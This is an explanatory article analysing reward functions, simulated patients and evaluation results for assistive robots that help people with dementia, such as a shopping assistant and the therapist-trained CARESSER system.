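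GPT-5 can also misclassify the person's state. In a sample conversation about a photograph of Glacier Bay, it sometimes classified difficulty describing the colour of the sky as confusion instead of an irrelevant answer. The robot then explained the question again, whereas the policy for an unconfused person would have moved on to an easy question. Zhao and colleagues think this makes the conversation flow more naturally. They may be right, but it also keeps the person on a question they could not answer.

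The missing offer is easy to restore with an added instruction for GPT-5 to count bad moments and give the person the choice after two in a row, as in training. Another instruction could end the session whenever the person asks.

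## A shopping assistant told to keep the person calm and help as little as possible

A robot that helps with shopping has a job to finish, so it can't simply change the subject when things get difficult, as a reminiscence robot can. In January 2025, Yuan and colleagues published a reward function for this situation that covers the person's mood, the task and the amount of help. They wanted the robot to keep people in a positive mood and to get them out of difficulties with "minimum but effective assistance" so that they complete the task. They hoped minimal help would keep people involved, give them more autonomy and perhaps slow the disease.

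The assistant is designed for Pepper, a humanoid robot, although the same policy could run on a phone or computer. In the published tests, it assisted only a simulated person with early or moderate dementia.

### The simulated shopper

A session consists of tasks, such as choosing three items on a shopping list and then picking out the right cash. Each task has subtasks, such as finding the first item. Yuan and colleagues call each attempt at a subtask a trial. After five failed trials the robot moves on to the next subtask, because repeated failure might upset the person.

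At every time step, the simulated person either is or is not forgetful, confused, angry and disengaged. Four yes-or-no conditions make 2⁴ = 16 states, and each session starts with none of the conditions present. If the robot gives no help, they change like this in each step:

| Condition | Chance that it starts | What raises that chance (percentage points) | Chance that it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
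| Forgetful | 30% | Confused, angry or disengaged: +7 each | 1% |
| Confused | 30% | Forgetful +5, angry +8, disengaged +10 | 1% |
| Angry | 5% | Forgetful +6, confused +8, disengaged +20 | 0% |
| Disengaged | 20% | Forgetful +2, confused +2, angry +10 | 1% |

For example, someone who is both forgetful and confused has a 5 + 6 + 8 = 19% chance of becoming angry. The published numbers may have their rows and columns swapped. Yuan and colleagues write that anger affects the other conditions most, but in the numbers as printed, disengagement does. With the rows and columns switched, anger would raise the chance of disengagement by 20 points, which fits their description better.

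If the conditions arise independently, a simulated person who has none of them has a 63% chance of showing at least one in the next step. Without help, a forgetful person has only about a 5% chance of remembering within five trials, and an angry person never calms down. The simulated person is therefore much less likely to recover alone than the man at the kitchen counter, who might notice the teabag if his wife waits.

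Yuan and colleagues based the probabilities on their own assumptions and on qualitative observations from earlier studies. They call these simplifications, and note that the model describes a general case and leaves out the differences among people with dementia. So they call the robot's help personalised because it responds to the person's current condition, although the robot has never had to distinguish one person from another.

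### What each kind of help does

| Assistance level | Forgetful or confused | Angry or disengaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | As in the table above | As in the table above |
| Encouragement | No effect | Persists 5% of the time, never starts |
| Cue | Forgetfulness persists 40% of the time and confusion 60%, neither starts | No effect |
| Instruction | Each persists 5% of the time, neither starts | No effect |

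Only encouragement relieves anger, and it works 95% of the time, whatever made the person angry. Cues and instructions help only with memory and understanding. No kind of help makes anyone angrier, so the robot cannot learn that stepping in too soon may irritate someone.

In this model, skipping a subtask also gives an angry or disengaged person a 50% chance of leaving that state. An angry person has no chance of calming down if the robot instead lets them continue without help. But the robot cannot choose to skip a subtask and has to wait until the fifth trial has failed.

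### The reward function

In symbols, the reward for one step is:

r = −F − C − 5A − D − ΔN(trials) − ΔN(steps) + (50 + h) × (subtask complete) − 10 × (subtask skipped) + 20 × (task complete)

F, C, A and D are 1 if the person is forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged, respectively, and 0 if not. ΔN is the increase in the number of trials or time steps. The assistance penalty, h, depends on the assistance level.

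| Event | Weight |
|---|---|
| The person is forgetful, confused or disengaged | −1 for each |
| The person is angry | −5 |
| Another trial | −1 |
| Another time step | −1 |
| Subtask complete | +50 |
| ... with no assistance | 0 |
| ... with encouragement | −1 |
| ... with a cue | −3 |
| ... with an instruction | −5 |
| Subtask skipped | −10 |
| Task complete | +20 |

Each trial takes one time step, so the two penalties for time amount to a single penalty of 2 per step.

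The assistance penalty applies only in the step that completes a subtask. This follows from the brackets in the equation and matches the paper's explanation. A robot that gave four useless instructions and then succeeded with a word of encouragement would have an assistance penalty of 1. The penalties in Autominder's successor and COACH were stricter, applying to every reminder or prompt whether or not it worked. The shopping robot loses 2 points for each failed step, even if it says nothing.

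The model also uses an unusual definition of a completed subtask, which requires only that the person has started it and shows none of the four conditions. It doesn't record whether the right can is in the basket. The robot would earn 50 points if the shopper were cheerful but holding the wrong soup, and nothing if the shopper were irritated but holding the right one. Real shoppers often finish a task while annoyed, or enjoy themselves and forget an item. The simulation can't represent either case, so the robot never has to choose between the person's mood and their success at the task.

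Yuan and colleagues explain the order of the weights but not their sizes. Anger has the largest penalty of the four conditions because the robot should deal with it first, and an instruction has a larger penalty than encouragement because it is more intrusive. They don't explain why a step of anger should count the same as a subtask completed by instruction. They mention a discussion of ethical considerations in their introduction, but the paper has no such section. They come closest when they call for ethicists to help refine the simulated person.

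### Looking for the soup

In this invented example, which uses the published numbers, a woman is looking for the soup on her list. Each reward depends on her condition after the robot has spoken.

1. She has none of the four conditions. The robot gives a cue, "What's first on your list?", and she becomes angry, which had a 5% chance of happening. The reward is −5 for the anger and −2 for the step, or −7. The cue itself carries no penalty because the subtask isn't finished.
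2. The robot encourages her. Her anger passes, but she is now forgetful and confused. The reward is −1 − 1 − 2 = −4.
3. The robot tells her to pick up the red can. Both conditions clear and no new one appears, so the subtask is complete. The reward is 50 − 5 − 2 = 43.

The last step had only about a 56% chance of going this well, because she could have become angry or disengaged. The three rewards add up to 32. If she had found the soup on the first trial without help, the robot would have earned 50 − 2 = 48. The 16-point difference comes from the instruction (5), her anger (5), the two extra steps (4), and her being forgetful and confused (2).

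Skipping the subtask would have been much worse than completing it by the most intrusive means, which is only 5 points worse than letting her do it alone. If she had been forgetful through all five trials, the robot would have lost 3 points each time and another 10 for the skip, for a total of −25.

### A positive mood that is only the absence of a bad one

The first of the two principles was to keep people in a positive mood, but the four conditions in the reward function can only subtract points, so the highest possible mood score in a step is 0. The assistant gets the same mood score whether a woman is delighted to find her favourite soup or feels little about it.

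Zhao and colleagues, from the same group, trained a reminiscence robot with a reward that was higher for a good mood than for a neutral one. By contrast, the shopping robot's reward slightly discourages trying to cheer the person up, because making them laugh earns no points and the step spent on a joke loses 2.

Of the four bad moods on the list, only anger and disengagement are emotional, since forgetfulness and confusion are cognitive difficulties. Yuan and colleagues name anxiety in their introduction as one of the feelings that disrupt daily tasks, but the list includes neither anxiety nor sadness, so a frightened person who follows every instruction would count as having no difficulty.

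This modest target has some merit. Most people don't expect to be delighted while counting out cash, and a robot that gets no reward for visible happiness won't abandon the shopping to play music, a behavior the Delft robot's reward might encourage. But the robot is rewarded when the person is attentive and not angry, which "calm and cooperative" would describe more accurately than "positive".

### What the robot learned

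The robot learned by Q-learning over 6,000 rounds of 30 shopping trips each, 180,000 in total. Yuan and colleagues tried two ways of exploring. One robot chose a random action 10% of the time throughout, while the other started with entirely random actions and gradually reduced their share towards 3%. In every round, they also tested the current policy on 40 trips.

Both robots ended with an average return of about 140, roughly the value of three completed subtasks. A robot that chose its actions at random got about 70. This shows that the robots learned, but random choice is easy to beat. The paper doesn't compare them with a simple rule such as "encourage anyone who is angry or disengaged, and instruct everyone else". That rule would probably do well, because it follows almost directly from the probabilities in the simulation. With COACH, too, planning had little measurable advantage over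 sensible hand-written rules.

The text of the paper describes the policy for these states:

| The person is | The robot |
|---|---|
| Angry, with or without other difficulties | Encourages |
| Forgetful and confused | Instructs |
| Only forgetful | Instructs |
| Only confused | Gives a cue |
| In no difficulty | Gives a cue (in the final policy) |

The model's assumptions determine the first row. In this model, anger ends only through encouragement or a skip, and a subtask cannot be complete while the person is angry. So the robot has to encourage first and deal with any confusion afterwards. This is reasonable in a shop, but the robot did not discover that it works on people.

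The third and fourth rows look reversed. A cue ends forgetfulness 60% of the time and confusion 40%, so if either difficulty gets the milder help, it should be forgetfulness. Yuan and colleagues present the difference as evidence that the robot adapts to how people respond. It may instead be a small error in the learned table, since a cue and an instruction probably lead to similar returns in these states.

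The robot also cannot start with mild help and increase it as needed, which is how an occupational therapist would find the minimum. Its state contains only the four conditions, with no count of earlier prompts, so a person who stays confused gets a cue at every trial until the subtask is skipped. COACH did count its prompts. The medication robot that Gangaraju and colleagues later built in the same laboratory starts with a spoken reminder, then adds gestures, and only then leads the person to the bottle and explains each step.

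### A cue for someone who is doing fine

The two robots agreed about every state except the one in which the person has no difficulty. Yuan and colleagues therefore compared three policies that differed only in that state:

| Action when the person has no difficulty | Average return |
|---|---|
| Cue | 144.3 |
| Instruction | 139.2 |
| Encouragement | 133.5 |

They chose the cue, and attributed the disagreement to the randomness of the simulated person, which made the best action in this state hard to identify. None of the three policies left the person alone. The paper's description of the policy mentions no other state in which the robot gives no help, and judging by the published numbers, there shouldn't be one. Difficulties hardly ever end by themselves in this model, and encouragement never does harm and carries a penalty of at most 1 point, so it is always better than giving no help.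 A person with no difficulty gets a cue because cues also prevent new lapses in this model.

This state matters more than the other 15 because every session starts in it, and so does every subtask that follows a completed one. Completing a subtask means having none of the four conditions. The robot therefore speaks at the start of nearly every subtask, before the person has had a chance to try. For example, a woman who has just found her soup and is reaching for it hears "Is there anything missing?"

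That is hard to reconcile with minimal help. In the model, she would manage the next step without a cue 37% of the time, and in those cases the cue is over-assistance. Yuan and colleagues do not comment on this. They take the 144.3 as support for the method, but warn that a higher return doesn't necessarily mean better care.

### One language model in three roles

Everything described so far concerns numbers, but a robot in a shop has to respond to what people say and do. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to play the person, assess the person's condition, and speak for the robot.

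For the first job, GPT-4o receives the four conditions as a list of zeros and ones, along with the task, the conversation so far and the robot's latest remark. It describes how an older adult with moderate dementia would behave. With no difficulties, the simulated person picked up cans one at a time, checked the labels and said the chicken noodle soup was not the right one. When disengaged, the person looked down at the table and said hesitantly that everything on the list was there.

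GPT-4o's second job is to turn that description back into four zeros and ones, but its instructions for the two jobs define emotions differently. When GPT-4o plays the person, its instructions list frustration as a sign of anger. When it reads the person's description, its instructions define confusion as "Observable frustration, which might be subtle or pronounced". It could easily mistake mild anger for confusion. The policy would then give a cue instead of encouragement, and in the simulation a cue has no effect on anger. The paper doesn't report how often the readings were correct. It describes one error, in which the person asked what to do next and GPT-4o took this for forgetfulness. The policy for a forgetful person would have called for an instruction.

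For the third job, GPT-4o turns the chosen assistance level into a sentence. The robot speaks even at the "no assistance" level, because the instructions define it as "State the task without assistance" and require the exact words the robot should say. If a future policy did select this level, the robot would still remind the person of the task.

Yuan and colleagues tried four versions of these instructions, with long or short definitions of the assistance levels, and with or without the person's current condition. They saw no significant differences in the conversations. The simulation could not have shown which version works best on people, because the simulated person's next condition depends only on the assistance level, so an instruction from the robot has the same effect whether it is phrased kindly or rudely.

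In one exchange, the simulated person said, "I already did it! ... This is just annoying". The robot answered that the person was doing great and that it understood the frustration. Yuan and colleagues describe this reply as empathetic, and perhaps it was, but if the person had already finished, it would have been better to agree and move on.

They judged the conversations reasonable from their own reading, informed by backgrounds in dementia care. They acknowledge that this isn't a formal evaluation, that language models can produce stereotypes and false information, and that small changes to the instructions can greatly change the output. They planned to consult dementia-care experts first and then let people with Alzheimer's disease talk to the robot.

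### What experts said about a newer simulated person

In 2026, Gangaraju and colleagues collected expert ratings of a newer simulator. The average rating stayed between about 3.5 and 4 out of 5 throughout the conversation. The experts commented on 20 of the 112 turns, mostly the weaker ones. Nine comments concerned the steps of the task, for example when the simulated person planned several actions ahead. In five others, experts said that the person was too compliant and should have refused or hesitated more, and in four they said that someone at that stage would need more repeated prompting.

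The complaint about compliance matters most when a robot learns from the simulated person. If that person follows instructions too readily, help looks more effective than it is, and the robot has less incentive to withhold it. The 2025 shopper is an extreme case, because a single instruction ends confusion 95% of the time.

However, the ratings cannot validate the 2025 probabilities, because the newer simulator doesn't use the four conditions. It gives a later language model only the stage of the disease, the setting and the current step of the task. The experts also played the carer, and in 54.5% of turns they wrote their own reply or edited a suggested one. Clinicians found the suggestions too wordy, and a robot whose lines come from a language model may well have the same problem.

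### From written descriptions to video

In the simulation, GPT-4o reads a written account that already mentions the person's averted eyes and wandering attention. A robot in a shop would have to detect these signs with a camera and a microphone. In *DementiaCare-Bench*, Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how well 12 current video-language models, which answer questions about video, understand scenes of dementia care. They wrote 2,023 multiple-choice questions about 94 clips from training films for carers, in which actors play the people with dementia.

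The best models answered about 85% of the questions correctly, but a language model could answer half of them from general knowledge without seeing any frames. Accuracy fell by an average of 17 points on questions that require watching events in order. One leading open model did no better than chance at judging whether a carer's response was appropriate, and the shopping robot would need to make a similar judgement about its own behaviour. The 2025 tests are therefore a poor guide to how well the robot would read a real person.

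Better video models would solve only part of the problem. Sheikholeslami and colleagues give the example of a person with dementia who pushes a carer's hand away while getting dressed. If the carer has just reached for the person's arm without warning, the person was probably startled, and the carer should step back and announce the next touch. If nothing happened before the push, it more likely means pain, and the carer should stop and look for the cause. The shopping robot's state does not include what happened before. If the robot makes a woman angry by interrupting her, it bases its next response only on her anger and tells her to keep going.

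## What changes when the shopping assistant's weights change

The shopping robot gives a cue at the start of nearly every subtask, even though the person is having no difficulty then and a successful cue carries a penalty of 3. Yuan and colleagues published both the probabilities and the weights, so readers can work out by hand why the penalty doesn't prevent these cues.

The method is to find the penalty at which giving a cue and staying silent are equally good. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) recommend finding such indifference points in any reward function and comparing them with the risks people would accept. This is one of eight checks they propose. Most of the driving reward functions they examined failed the first three.

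### The penalty at which silence wins

A woman with none of the four difficulties is about to look for her soup. She completes the subtask at the first attempt if she still has none of them after the robot has acted:

| The robot | Chance that all stays well for one step |
|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 37% |
| Encourages | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% |
| Gives a cue or an instruction | 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% |

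Let V be the value of success at the first attempt without help, L the value lost when that attempt fails, and x the penalty for a cue. The two options are then worth:

- silence: V − 0.63L
- a cue: V − 0.76x − 0.24L

The penalty x is multiplied by 0.76 because it applies only if the subtask is completed. Staying silent is better when 0.76x is greater than (0.63 − 0.24)L, so x must exceed about 0.51L.

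The 0.51 is the chance that the woman becomes forgetful or confused in the next step (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). In this model, a cue prevents both. Similarly, encouragement prevents anger and disengagement, which have a 24% chance of starting, so silence is better than encouragement only if the penalty for encouragement exceeds about 0.24L.

### What a failed attempt costs

Suppose she becomes forgetful. The robot loses 1 point for that, and then instructs her. If the instruction works, the robot loses another 2 points for the extra step, 5 for the instruction, and 2.5 because the reward of 50 arrives one step later and the discount factor is 0.95, for a total of roughly 10. But an instruction completes the subtask only 66% of the time here, mainly because she may become angry or disengaged in the meantime. The loss is about 14 once further attempts are included.

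The same calculation gives about 14 for confusion, 15 for disengagement, 19 for anger, and between 16 and 30 for combinations. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, puts L at about 16. Silence therefore beats a cue only if the penalty for a cue is above 8, and the actual penalty is 3.

The formula is approximate because it assumes every failure loses the same amount of reward. The losses vary, although they average about 16 after both silence and a cue. The formula also ignores the limit of five trials and the rest of the shopping trip, and accounting for either would make L larger. A failed attempt takes about two extra steps to put right, so if another 100 points are still to come, the delay reduces the total by almost 10 more.

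The calculation ranks a cue first, an instruction second and encouragement third, the same order as the published returns. A cue and an instruction have the same chance of success in this state, so the gap between their returns comes only from the penalties, at 0.76 × (5 − 3) = 1.5 points per subtask. The published gap of 5.1 would fit a trip of three or four subtasks.

One published choice does not fit the printed probabilities. The robot gives a cue to someone who is only confused, although a cue then completes the subtask 27% of the time and an instruction 64%. Instructing scores about 4 points higher, even after its larger penalty. That gap seems large for a small error in the learned table, and both robots learned the same choice, so the program may have used numbers that differ from the printed ones.

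### Help that fails is free

The robot receives no assistance penalty for unsuccessful help, and an angry person cannot complete a subtask in this model, so the robot loses only time when it gives an angry person orders.

This creates a loophole when the woman is both forgetful and disengaged. If the robot encourages her first and finishes with an instruction, the penalty is 5. If it instructs her first, while she is too disengaged to finish, and then completes the subtask with encouragement, the penalty is 1, even though she has heard the same two prompts. At the published weights, instructing first isn't worthwhile because she may forget again while the robot is encouraging her. But raising the penalty for instructions would make that order more attractive, and the robot could then give its instructions earlier.

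Penalizing every use of help would close the loophole without making the robot silent. Staying silent would then earn more reward only if x exceeded about 0.39L. Counting failed help would raise L to about 18 or 19, so the threshold would be about 7. That is lower than 8 but still more than twice the actual penalty.

Penalizing time twice has a smaller effect. Knox and colleagues advise against measuring the same outcome twice. Dropping one of the two time penalties would lower L by about 2 and the threshold by about 1.

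### Turning the weights up and down

The table shows what the robot would do with someone who has no difficulty if a designer changed only some of the weights. These results come from the same hand calculation.

| Change | Best action |
|---|---|
| None | Cue |
| Penalty for a cue raised above 5 | Instruction |
| Penalties for cues and instructions both raised to 10 | Encouragement |
| All three assistance penalties doubled | Cue |
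| All three assistance penalties raised to 25 | Silence |
| Anger weight changed from −5 to 0 or to −20 | Cue |
| Completion reward changed from 50 to 10 or to 200 | Cue |

The second row shows the most awkward result. If a designer tries to reduce cues by raising only their penalty, the robot gives instructions instead, because an instruction works just as well in this state and now carries a smaller penalty.

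Doubling all three penalties has little effect because it also raises the penalty for the help the woman will need if she loses track. That help would probably be an instruction, which now carries a penalty of 10, so an early cue can avoid a larger penalty later. If all help carried the same penalty, it would have to be about 12 before the robot did better by staying silent, even on the last subtask of the trip.

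A larger anger weight makes the robot help slightly more. At a weight of −20, the threshold for silence rises from about 8 to about 10. Encouragement stops anger from starting, but it also leaves the person more likely to become forgetful or confused. Those conditions make anger more likely in the following steps, so the total amount of anger is about the same and the robot does not switch to encouragement.

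Setting the anger weight to zero changes little either, because the robot still can't earn the 50 points until the woman is no longer angry. Behaviour changes sharply only at a weight of several hundred. The robot would then keep encouraging a calm but forgetful woman until the subtask was skipped, because any useful help would leave some risk of her becoming angry.

The completion reward matters less than its size suggests, because a failed attempt usually only delays it. The threshold is still above 6 when the reward is 10 points instead of 50, and it is about 15 when the reward is 200, so a higher completion reward also favours speaking early.

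### A simulated person who can hardly manage alone

The weights look more reasonable when expressed as probability thresholds. With L at 16, a penalty of 3 means the robot should give a cue only if the chance of forgetfulness or confusion in the next step is above 3/16, or about 19%. It should encourage only if the chance of anger or disengagement is above 1/16, or about 6%. A carer might well find these thresholds sensible, or could at least say whether they are too low. For the simulated person, the chances are 51% and 24%, both well above the thresholds, so the robot always has a reason to speak.

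Those percentages are assumptions. If forgetfulness and confusion each started in 10% of steps instead of 30%, the best opening would be encouragement rather than a cue, even with the same weights. Silence would be best only if anger and disengagement were also rarer.

The rule that only encouragement calms an angry person is also an assumption. Evidence from care suggests that an instruction can help or hurt, depending on how the helper gives it. Backhouse, Killett and colleagues (2025), in *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals*, combined 71 sources with 15 interviews and found many ways to make help more acceptable, including giving the person a sense of control, making the care feel manageable and meeting needs such as pain relief. They also cite research linking controlling or patronising talk with more refusals, and clear, concise instructions with fewer.

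Care partners interviewed for *Care partner evaluation of the behaviors in the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory* named "being told what to do" as one trigger of aggressive behaviour. *Mealtime caregiving approaches and behavioral symptoms in persons living with dementia* (Lee, Lee and McConnell, 2021) analysed 86 videos of 30 care home residents, most of them severely impaired. Agitated behaviour lasted longer when carers spoke in a controlling way or said nothing. The videos can't show which came first, since a carer may become controlling in response to agitation. The simulation includes neither link, and the two have opposite implications for how much the assistant should say.

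Adding the first one would soon change the policy. If opening with a cue made about 15 more people in 100 angry, starting with encouragement would be better.

### Fourteen experts test a newer simulated person

Gangaraju and colleagues' 2026 simulator uses a language model, GPT-5-mini, instead of the table of probabilities to generate the simulated person's reactions. Fourteen experts tested it in 18 sessions. Half were clinicians and most were researchers, but seven had no caring role of their own.

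Their realism ratings varied with the task. Taking medicine scored 4.2 out of 5 in the early stage of Alzheimer's and 3.6 in the late stage, while eating a meal scored about 3.3 in the middle and late stages. These differences are tentative because most combinations of task and stage appeared in only one session. The overall average of about 3.5 to 4 may also be too high, because half the sessions ended within about six turns and the less convincing ones may have ended sooner.

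The 20 turns that drew comments had these faults, sometimes more than one at once:

| Fault in the simulated behaviour | Turns | Average realism |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible steps or planning in the task | 9 | 2.67 |
| Too compliant | 5 | 2.80 |
| Too able or too impaired for the stage | 5 | 3.00 |
| Unnatural, often over-polished language | 5 | 3.00 |
| Wrong for the care setting | 4 | 2.00 |
| Should have needed more prompting | 4 | 3.75 |

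The lowest-rated faults are not necessarily the ones that would mislead a robot most. Turns that didn't fit the care setting got the lowest ratings. In one, the simulated person kept medicines in their own room, although assisted-living homes store them centrally. A nurse would easily spot this error, but it would hardly affect how much help a robot learned to give. Turns in which the person should have needed more prompting scored 3.75, close to the overall average, even though this fault directly affects what amount of help works.

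A robot would learn to help too much if the simulated person is too compliant, and too little if the person is too able. Nobody has yet trained a robot on this simulator, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which of these faults would have the larger effect.

The missing probabilities can only come from observing people with dementia. A robot's choice between silence and encouragement depends on whether people become angry or disengaged in 5% of steps or in 24%.

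Another simulated person did worse until its makers fine-tuned the model behind it. In *DemMA*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate the realism of simulated people with nine types of dementia. A language model given only a personal background scored 1.8 out of 5, and adding a description of the symptoms raised this to 2.2. A model fine-tuned on 2,709 conversations, which language models wrote and experts checked, scored 3.7. Language models acting as judges rated the fine-tuned model noticeably higher than the experts did, between 4.1 and 4.3. Song and colleagues warn that the training conversations may lack rare behaviour and the quirks of real relationships between carers and the people they help.

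### Do policies learned on simulated people carry over?

Simulated customers are easier to study than simulated people with dementia, and they are too cooperative in a similar way. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people role-play customers of an airline or a shop and gave the same 165 tasks to 31 simulators. On a scale of how closely they matched human behaviour and judgement, one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another. GPT-4o, which played the 2025 shopper, scored 71.2, and GPT-5-mini scored 71.5. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for the human customers. The customer service program succeeded in 64% of tasks with people and in up to 78% with simulators.

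Zhou and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to clinical settings. The results also apply only indirectly to the shopping robot, because it learned from the table of probabilities and GPT-4o only put the resulting moods into words.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained writing assistants by reinforcement learning on different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the assistants. Training with a language model told to play a person raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulated user had learned from records of real conversations, people preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time.

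The shopping robot's rise from about 70 to about 140 is the same kind of result as the rise from 68.5 to 88.5. It shows that the robot learned to do well with its simulated person, but the results from the writing assistants show that such a gain can bring no benefit to real people.

An agent trained with a simulated person can still do almost as well with a real one. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), an agent that finds and moves objects learned to ask a simulated person which object was meant. It then completed 27 of 50 tasks with a real person and 29 with the simulated one, even though the real answers averaged 4 words and the simulated ones 30. However, the person only had to identify an object. The agent didn't have to predict whether someone would lose track, recover or take offence, which is what a helper's policy depends on.

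Suh and colleagues suggest testing a trained policy on simulators it wasn't trained on, which is cheaper than a trial with people. For the shopping robot, the test could use a steadier simulated person, for whom forgetfulness and confusion each start in 10% of steps. She would manage the first attempt alone 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.76 = 62% of the time. The robot would still give her a cue at the start of every subtask, because its state doesn't include how steady she is, and most of those cues would be over-assistance. Its return would be at least as high as in training, so a tester would also have to count how often she could have managed without the cue.

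## Robots whose level of help is set by therapists and carers

The steadier shopper rarely needs a cue, and a therapist who knew her could have told the robot's designers so. CARESSER, a system from Barcelona, gives a robot this kind of knowledge before it meets the person. Andriella, Torras and colleagues (2022) argue in *Introducing CARESSER* that no single hand-written reward function can suit everyone with cognitive impairment. CARESSER instead infers a reward function for each person from how a therapist helps, much as COACH's designers had hoped to infer weights from carers' criticism.

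### The earlier version with personas

The team began with a hand-written reward function. In 2019, Andriella, Torras and Alenyà, in *Learning Robot Policies Using a High-Level Abstraction Persona-Behaviour Simulator*, trained a robot to help people sort five numbered tokens on a board. A carer would rate someone's memory, attention, reactivity and hearing from 1 to 5, and a simulator would turn the ratings into a "persona", a simulated person with those abilities. (The tests left out hearing.) A correct move earned the robot:

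r = (5 − tokens placed) × (4 − attempt) × (5 − assistance level)

The levels of help ran from 0, where the robot told the person it was their turn, to 4, where it handed them the right token. The penalty for a wrong move grew with the level of help, and the penalty for running out of attempts was 100.

With one token placed, a correct first attempt earns 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 at level 0 and 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 at level 4, so the reward strongly favours minimal help. If only that move counted, level 0 would be the better choice whenever it worked more than one time in five, even if handing over the token at level 4 always worked.

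The robot practised on each persona for 10,000 exercises. It gave "Paul", who had severe dementia, the two strongest levels of help about 70% of the time, and "Rachel", who had no impairment, level 0 about 85% of the time. *Evaluation of Personas and Daily Activity Maps to Inform Clinical Care* (Nyamathi, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) evaluates personas for training and designing care robots as well.

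### The board and the seven assistance levels

CARESSER's board has 20 cells. Fifteen numbered tokens lie in the lower three rows, and the person must move five of them to the top row in the right order, for example the odd numbers from highest to lowest. A wrong token goes back where it came from. If the person fails four times to place the same token, the robot places it, so an exercise takes between 5 and 20 attempts.

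| Assistance level | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Says that it is the person's turn |
| 1 | Encourages |
| 2 | Repeats the rule of the exercise |
| 3 | Points to the row with the right token |
| 4 | Points to the area |
| 5 | Points to the token |
| 6 | Offers the token |

The researchers chose these levels after watching a therapist work with 11 people. Those with dementia often forgot the aim of the exercise, so the researchers made repeating the rule a separate level. Repeating the rule later proved the most effective help when someone was stuck.

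Before it speaks, the robot waits for the therapist's average waiting time, which is the same for everyone. It doesn't learn how long to wait, and silence isn't one of the listed options, although the COACH trial suggested that a longer pause can be enough to get someone to continue.

### Learning from one therapist

The robot's first policy for each person comes from these steps:

1. The therapist fills in a questionnaire. He rates from 0 to 5 how likely the person is to find the right token on the first attempt, for example, and how likely he would be to give each kind of help.
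2. He does the exercise with the person six times. The board records the moves, and a researcher labels his help.
3. The program builds two probability models. One predicts the person's next move and its speed, and the other predicts the therapist's help. The questionnaire covers situations that never came up.
4. The two models play out many simulated exercises together.
5. Inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward function that would produce similar help. It considers how close the exercise is to completion, the number of attempts, the assistance level, and the person's moves and reaction times. If a candidate reward function leads to help that averages level 3 and the simulated therapist averages level 2, the program adjusts the weights until the averages match.
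6. A planner computes the best policy for that reward function, with one action for each of 36 states.

The paper gives no example of the inferred weights, so readers can't work out the exchange rate between mistakes and help.

After each round with the robot, the program updates both models, giving the latest round a weight of 60% and the previous estimate 40%. The therapist's original data therefore have a direct weight of 40% in the robot's second round and only about 1% (0.4⁵) in its sixth, when the program is mostly imitating the robot's own earlier help. The therapist's influence lasts longer through the target that the program uses to adjust that help.

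### When to challenge and when to support

The target is the person's average performance with the therapist. Suppose a woman needed an average of 12 attempts with the therapist but only 8 with the robot. The program treats this as a sign that she can handle more of a challenge, so in the next simulation the therapist sometimes gives milder help than usual. If she had needed 16 attempts with the robot, the simulated therapist would sometimes give stronger help. The program repeats the simulation until her simulated performance is back near the target, then computes a new reward function and policy. In the next round, the robot might repeat the rule where before it would have pointed to the row.

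This rule is based on challenge point theory, which holds that people learn best when a task is neither too easy nor too hard. But the rule can only change the help, not the exercise. Someone who makes no mistakes at level 0 needs a harder exercise, which the robot can't provide.

The rule doesn't use the person's mood, because the robot detects only what happens on the board. Andriella and colleagues left out facial expressions partly because people's faces showed little during the exercises. Their feelings were clearer from their movements and remarks.

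### Six rounds with a therapist and six with a robot

Twenty-two people completed the study at the day-care centres of a memory clinic. Twelve had mild dementia and ten had mild cognitive impairment. Each did six rounds with the therapist and, about a week later, six with a robot called TIAGo. Each set took roughly an hour, and the program computed each new policy during a break of three to five minutes.

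| Average result | With the therapist | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per round (5 is perfect) | 11.55 | 9.42 |
| Variation between a person's rounds (standard deviation) | 2.34 | 1.73 |
| Share of help at levels 0 to 2 | 58% | 66% |
| Mental demand, from 1 to 10 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Effort, from 1 to 10 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Frustration, from 1 to 10 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

People made fewer mistakes with the robot even though it gave milder help. They found the exercise more demanding but not significantly more frustrating. This looks like a good result for minimal help, but practice may explain part of it because the robot always came second. Andriella and colleagues think this unlikely, because the participants already did similar exercises in their daily therapy. The novelty of a robot may also have made people concentrate harder. The milder help may be a result of the better performance rather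 than its cause, since people who make fewer mistakes need strong help less often.

Andriella and colleagues also conclude that the robot kept performance steadier than the therapist did, but fewer attempts leave less room for variation. As a share of the average number of attempts, the variation was nearly the same, at about 20% with the therapist and 18% with the robot.

The therapist sat behind each person and rated the robot's choices of help from 1 to 5. His average rating rose from 3.5 in the first round to 4.8 in the last. The program never used these ratings, so they are a separate check on what it learned. His approval rose as the direct weight of his own example fell. He may have liked the adjustments or simply got used to the robot. The study didn't include a comparison with a robot that kept its first policy, which would have helped to settle this.

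*Enhancing Robot Assistive Behaviour with Reinforcement Learning and Theory of Mind* (2024) continued this line of research with a robot that helps people play a memory game. The robot learned in simulation how to assist, then played with 56 visitors to a fair rather than with people with dementia.

### Photographs and life stories from carers

With the reminiscence robot that Zhao and colleagues described in 2026, carers choose what the conversation is about but don't directly control how much help the robot gives, because the researchers wrote the instructions for its language model, GPT-4o. Before the session, carers upload photographs and answer questions about the person's life, favourite activities and emotional triggers. The person picks a photograph on a tablet. GPT-4o then uses the carer's notes, the person's latest reply and snapshots of their face to adapt the topic, tone and depth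 of the conversation. Some people needed a slower pace or longer pauses, and Zhao and colleagues propose letting staff adjust such settings themselves.

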